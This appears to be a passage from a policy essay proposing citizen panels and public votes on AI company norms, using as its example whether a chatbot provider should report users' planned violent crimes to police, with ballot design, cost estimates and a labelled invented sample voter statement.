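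The most likely failure is that no vote is held, because most countries have no procedure for putting this kind of question to voters. Neighbouring countries might also choose different rules, and users could then disguise their location to get the rules that give them more privacy.

### Who sets the question

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. The same division works for a mass vote. Voters can set the general rule on reporting, but staff have to decide quickly whether a particular user is dangerous.

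A developer knows its product best, but it could win by choosing the options. Suppose voters' first choices are:

- keep every disclosure private: 35 percent
- report imminent violence: 25 percent
- report any credible plan for a crime: 40 percent

If supporters of full privacy and supporters of wide reporting all prefer the middle rule to the other side's, the middle rule beats full privacy by 65 to 35 and wide reporting by 60 to 40. Yet wide reporting would win a three-way vote with 40 percent. A ballot that offered only full privacy and wide reporting would leave out the most acceptable rule. Each vote should therefore be between one proposed change and the current rule.

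The public should be able to propose that change by petition. Frazier would let members of the public submit a constitution if it had 100,000 electronic signatures. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions another route, a Belgian proposal for a permanent citizens' body that could decide whether to hold a referendum.

An independent office should write the ballot wording. In Oregon, the attorney general drafts an initiative's title, and the public has ten business days to comment. Voters who commented can then ask the state's Supreme Court for a different title, according to the Oregon Legislature. An AI vote could copy this process and also test the wording by asking a few hundred people what a "yes" would do. Washington's ergonomics vote shows why the test is worth doing.

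People would probably object first to the word "crime", which covers shoplifting as well as murder and, in some countries, criticising the government. A better question is "Should the company keep private what users tell its chatbot about a violent crime they are planning?" A "yes" would stop staff from telling the police unless a court ordered it, and a "no" would keep the current rule.

Petitions have a weakness too, because a rich or well-organised group can gather signatures for a question that few other people care about, much as activists used ready-made comments to trigger a Facebook vote. Accepting signatures only from registered voters would help a little.

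### How the panel is drawn

Oregon's method needs few changes. Organisers should match the panel to the electorate on education as well as on the traits Oregon's law requires, and balance it between people who lean towards privacy and people who lean towards preventing violence.

A larger panel would include more kinds of experience. If a group makes up 5 percent of the electorate, a random panel of 24 has a 29 percent chance of including nobody from it (0.95²⁴). For Frazier's council of 100, the chance is below 1 percent. But 100 people cannot easily write a page together, which Frazier's council would not have to do because it would only select texts others had written. It is cheaper to keep the panel at 24 and call people with unusual but relevant experience as witnesses.

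People who distrust the police or technology companies may be the least willing to spend four days on this subject. Good pay and a follow-up phone call would persuade some of them. Organisers should also publish how the volunteers compared with the electorate, so that critics can see who is missing.

### Who testifies

Each campaign should choose its own advocates, and the panelists should choose the neutral witnesses. For this question they would probably want to hear from:

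- the staff who read flagged conversations
- police officers who receive the reports
- a psychiatrist who treats patients with violent thoughts
- a relative of someone killed in an attack that a report might have prevented
- someone whom the police visited because of a mistaken report

The panel would also need figures that only the company and the police have. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that number. Without knowing what the police found, nobody can tell whether the referrals mostly stopped attacks or mostly frightened harmless people. Regular reports should begin in early 2027.

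Some published figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. These are government requests to the company for data, not reports by the company to the police. A hurried panelist could easily compare 28 with 200 and conclude that reporting had risen sharply.

The developer should have to promise to provide the data before the panel is drawn. An independent researcher could examine confidential records and report totals to the panel. If the developer still withholds something or releases only the flattering parts, the panel should tell voters exactly what it asked for and did not get.

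### What the statement contains

The page should list the findings, with the number of panelists who agree with each, and then the best reasons on both sides. It should also show voters which priorities favour a yes vote and which favour a no vote. Oregon's statewide panels included a tally of panelists' votes on the measure, but this panel should not vote on the measure at all, because the choice between confidentiality and safety depends on values and because a tally could leak to a campaign.

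Here is a sample. **The company, the panel and every figure in it are invented.**

> **Question 1: Should Harbor keep private what users tell its chatbot about a violent crime they are planning?**
>
> **Yes** means Harbor's staff may not tell the police unless a court orders it.
> **No** keeps today's rule, under which staff tell the police when they believe a user may soon hurt someone.
>
> We are 24 voters chosen by lottery from people across the country who answered a letter. We studied this question for four days.
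>
> **What we found**
>
> - Last year Harbor's staff read 60,000 flagged conversations and reported 400 users to the police. (24 of 24 agree)
> - The police found a real plan in 50 cases, found no plan in 230, and could not tell in 120. (23 agree)
> - Nobody knows how many of the 50 would have gone on to attack someone. (24 agree)
> - If "yes" wins, Harbor's staff can still read flagged conversations and close accounts. (22 agree)
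> - Harbor has not studied how many people avoid seeking help because they fear being reported. (21 agree)
>
> **Reasons to vote yes**
>
> - Some people will tell a chatbot about violent thoughts before they tell anyone else. If fear of the police silences them, nobody can talk them out of violence.
> - In more than half of the cases, the police found no plan. A police visit can be frightening, and sometimes dangerous.
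>
> **Reasons to vote no**
>
> - Fifty people had real plans. Stopping even one attack could save several lives.
> - A trained person reads the conversation before Harbor calls the police.
>
> **How to use this page**
>
> You have a strong reason to vote yes if you care most about people being able to seek help in confidence, and a strong reason to vote no if you care most about stopping rare attacks.

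The fourth finding may be the most useful, because many people would take "keep private" to mean that nobody reads the conversation. Some would then vote "yes" for a protection the measure does not offer.

The third finding helps prevent the easiest abuse of the page, an advertisement claiming that Harbor "stopped 50 attacks", but a campaign could still quote the second finding and leave out the third. The closing advice could also mislead, because someone who cares most about stopping attacks might still vote "yes" after deciding that fear of reports does more harm than the reports prevent. Organisers should test the page on ordinary readers before the panel approves the final text.

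### How it reaches voters

In a national vote, the state should print the page in the official booklet and mail the booklet with the ballot or shortly before. A separate letter would cost far more and look like advertising.

In a vote of users, the statement could appear on screen immediately before the ballot, so voters would have the two together, as Oregonians do when they vote at home. The audience could be very large, since Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But people are used to tapping through notices, and nobody has measured how many would read this one.

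The company would also control the screen, so it could make the "skip" button large and bright or show a cheerful message about its safety record just above the page. An independent election office should therefore design the screen and show the two sides in random order. The chatbot could quote the page when users ask about the vote, but it should not write its own version.

### How much voters would learn

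Readership has ranged from 23 percent for a flyer in Aargau to 76 percent in Korsholm, with Oregon at 44 percent. In the American experiments, reading a statement raised the chance of a correct answer by about 10 percentage points. People at home or on a phone may read less carefully, so the table also shows a gain half as large.

| Share who read the statement | Gain for all voters if readers gain 5 points | Gain for all voters if readers gain 10 points |
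|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 44% | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 76% | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |

Among 10 million voters, about 115,000 to 760,000 more would know a typical fact from the page. The top figure is optimistic, because Korsholm's voters were deciding the future of their own town. Even at that figure, if 44 percent knew the fact to begin with, nearly half of voters would still not know it on polling day, so the page would not produce an informed electorate.

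### What several countries would cost

Police practice and the law differ between countries, so each country needs its own panel. A country with two main languages could use one panel with interpreters, as Korsholm did. Oregon's estimates run from $75,000 for a single short review to about $156,000 for each panel with staff. Suppose five countries vote, using seven languages, and translating and checking the material costs $20,000 to $40,000 per language. (The translation figures are guesses.) The total would be

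- low: 5 × $75,000 + 7 × $20,000 = $515,000
- high: 5 × $156,000 + 7 × $40,000 = $1,060,000

Prices have risen since Oregon made its estimates, and wages vary between countries, so these totals are rough.

A large AI company could afford panels even on a much bigger scale. Landemore mentions that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 70 languages within a week. Holding a panel in each of those languages would cost at least 70 × $75,000 = $5.25 million. The panels would take much longer than a week, but the panelists could question witnesses and each other.

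Mailing the statement to voters is the expensive part. If the five countries had 100 million voters in total and each letter cost 50 cents to print and mail, the bill would be $50 million, roughly 50 to 100 times the cost of the panels. This is a strong practical reason to hold the vote at a regular election and put the statement in a booklet the state already sends.

The developer could reasonably pay for the reviews, but it should hand the money to an election office before anyone knows the question. Otherwise it could fund only the reviews it expects to like.

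### How votes are counted

A national vote can follow the country's usual rules, but a vote of users needs new ones, starting with a check that each person votes only once. Checking identities is awkward in a vote about privacy, since a company that knows who voted might also learn how they voted. An outside election office should check identities, count the ballots and give the company only the totals.

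A turnout rule like Facebook's 30 percent can let opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. Suppose 20 percent of users want "yes" and 11 percent want "no". If they all vote, turnout is 31 percent and "yes" wins. If opponents making up 2 percent of users don't vote, turnout is 29 percent and the proposal fails.

A minimum number of "yes" votes would avoid this. For example, a proposal might pass only if "yes" gets more votes than "no" and at least 10 percent of eligible users vote "yes". Opponents would then never gain by abstaining instead of voting "no". But turnout in Facebook's votes was always far below 10 percent, so the AI company would need to test turnout before choosing the figure.

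The company could instead give ballots to 100,000 randomly selected users. If half of them voted, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point, though the half who voted might differ from the rest. This would be cheap and hard to manipulate, but it would deny almost every user a vote, which makes it closer to a very large poll than to a public vote.

### What the developer must do with the result

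A developer's promise to "take the result into account" is too weak. It would be better for the developer to keep a veto that it can use only on grounds fixed in advance. For the reporting rule, the developer should go further and accept a binding result, because the change is easy to carry out. Staff would stop sending one kind of report, and nobody would need to retrain a model.

The promise needs limits. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company could bind itself for two years or until a stated condition is met, and that a process agreed beforehand could decide whether a result is feasible. In the example, a court order or a new law requiring reports would override a "yes" vote. The company should publish those exceptions before the vote and add none afterwards.

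It should also tell voters exactly what it will do. The instructions for Anthropic's 2023 exercise, shown in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), told participants that the company would use their rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". A participant could easily have expected the company to use those rules in its public product, not mainly in a research model.

The most likely failure is that a company follows the wording of the result but not its purpose. After a "yes" vote, Harbor might stop calling the police but start sending the same names to a private security firm that calls the police. An outside auditor should check the company's records every six months and publish how many disclosures it made to outsiders. For a norm about the chatbot's own answers, the auditor would also have to test the model, which is harder.

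### When the norm is voted on again

Frazier would keep the council's chosen constitutions in place for two years, unless the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that new capabilities had made them inadequate. Two years also seems about right for the reporting rule, because it gives an auditor time to collect evidence without committing people to a rule for chatbots they can barely imagine.

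Some events should bring the vote forward. These might include a new law on reporting or an audit showing that the share of mistaken reports has doubled. Listing them in advance prevents the company from calling a new vote whenever it dislikes the last result.

A shocking crime should not lead to an immediate vote. In the weeks after Tumbler Ridge, it would have been very hard to discuss people who might avoid seeking help for fear of being reported, because nobody knows who they are. The rules could require at least four months between any trigger and polling day, about the time needed to select a panel and write a statement. The company might have to tighten its rule in the meantime, and should be free to do so temporarily.

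### Letting the panel decide

A developer could skip the mass vote and adopt the panel's conclusion. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for citizens' assemblies to have "real authority to set binding goals and constraints". Democracy Without Borders has published a proposal for a worldwide citizens' assembly that would replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board or sit alongside them.

A panel works better than a public vote for decisions that are detailed, frequent or dull. Suppose voters have chosen to keep the current reporting rule. Someone must still decide whether "imminent" means a day or a month, and whether the company should warn users before it calls the police. Few people would vote on these points, but a panel could settle several of them in a week and revisit them the next year.

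A random panel works less well for deciding the main question. If 55 percent of the public favours a rule, a random panel of 100 will have a majority against it about 13 percent of the time, before hearing any witnesses. Deliberation may improve the panel's judgement, but it doesn't show the losing side that most people disagree with them. A small group is also easier to lobby or threaten than an electorate.

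### The Irish sequence

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly helped to write a proposal on abortion, and the whole electorate then decided it in a referendum. Since 1983 the constitution had given a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In 2016 the parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens, chaired by a judge. They studied the subject over five weekends, and nearly two-thirds voted to allow abortion for any reason, though they disagreed about the time limit. A parliamentary committee then examined their recommendations, and the government drafted an amendment that would let the parliament legalise abortion.

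Voters approved the amendment in May 2018, with about 66 percent in favour. Landemore and colleagues cite this as one of the best-known successes of random selection, and One Project credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking decades-long political deadlocks. The assembly probably made it easier for politicians to act. But Irish opinion had been changing for years, so the result does not show how many votes the assembly changed.

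The Irish sequence does better than a review when nobody has yet written a good proposal. An assembly considering how a company should respond to planned crimes might reject both options on the ballot and suggest that the company alert a mental health crisis team before the police. A review panel could mention that idea on its page, but voters couldn't vote for it.

A review works better than an assembly once the text is fixed and the dispute is about its effects. It is also quicker. Ireland took about 18 months from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, which is a long time for a company that revises its rules several times a year. An assembly that has recommended a change is also a poor choice to write the case against it. For a rule meant to last, a country could have an assembly write the proposal and a panel with different members explain it to voters. That would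 roughly double the work before polling day, so it makes sense only for a few basic norms.

### A trial

A developer could test the design on a real norm in one country before asking everyone to vote. Two panels of 24 would study the reporting question separately, with different organisers, and each would write a statement. The election office would then divide a random sample of adults into four groups:

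1. a short neutral description of the question
2. the description and the first panel's statement, by post a week before voting
3. the description and the first panel's statement, on screen just before the ballot
4. the description and the second panel's statement, on screen just before the ballot

Comparing the second and third groups would show which delivery method works better. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much the result depends on which 24 people wrote the page and who organised their week. No published experiment on a review appears to have tested this.

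The election office should count each group's ballots separately. Researchers would then know how each group voted without relying on a survey or learning how any individual voted. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two groups, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400 voters,

or 17,600 in all. If only 44 percent of the postal group read the statement, readers would have to shift by about 7 points to move the whole group by 3. Researchers should still compare whole groups, not readers with non-readers.

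A survey after the vote would measure knowledge. Someone who has not seen either statement should write the questions, so that they include facts the panels left out. If 44 percent of people read a statement and those readers gain 10 points, the expected difference between groups is 4.4 points, and about 2,000 replies per group would be enough to detect it. A second survey a month later would show how much people remembered.

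Researchers should also ask people how they weigh confidential help against preventing rare attacks, a week before anyone sees a statement. If the statement helps, votes should match those priorities more closely in the groups that received it than in the others. If it changes votes without improving the match, it might be persuading people without helping them vote according to their priorities.

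Withholding the statement from some people would be unfair in a binding vote, so the trial vote should be advisory. A binding vote would follow, and everyone would receive a statement before it. But people may read less carefully when less is at stake, so the trial could underestimate the statement's effect. People may also show the statement to relatives in another group, which would hide part of its effect. Assigning whole households to the same group would reduce this problem.

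The developer and the researchers should publish in advance how they will use the results. If people in the on-screen groups learn no more than those who saw only the description, the binding vote should rely on post. If the two panels' statements produce results more than 3 points apart, one panel is too few, and voters should receive a page that both panels have approved.
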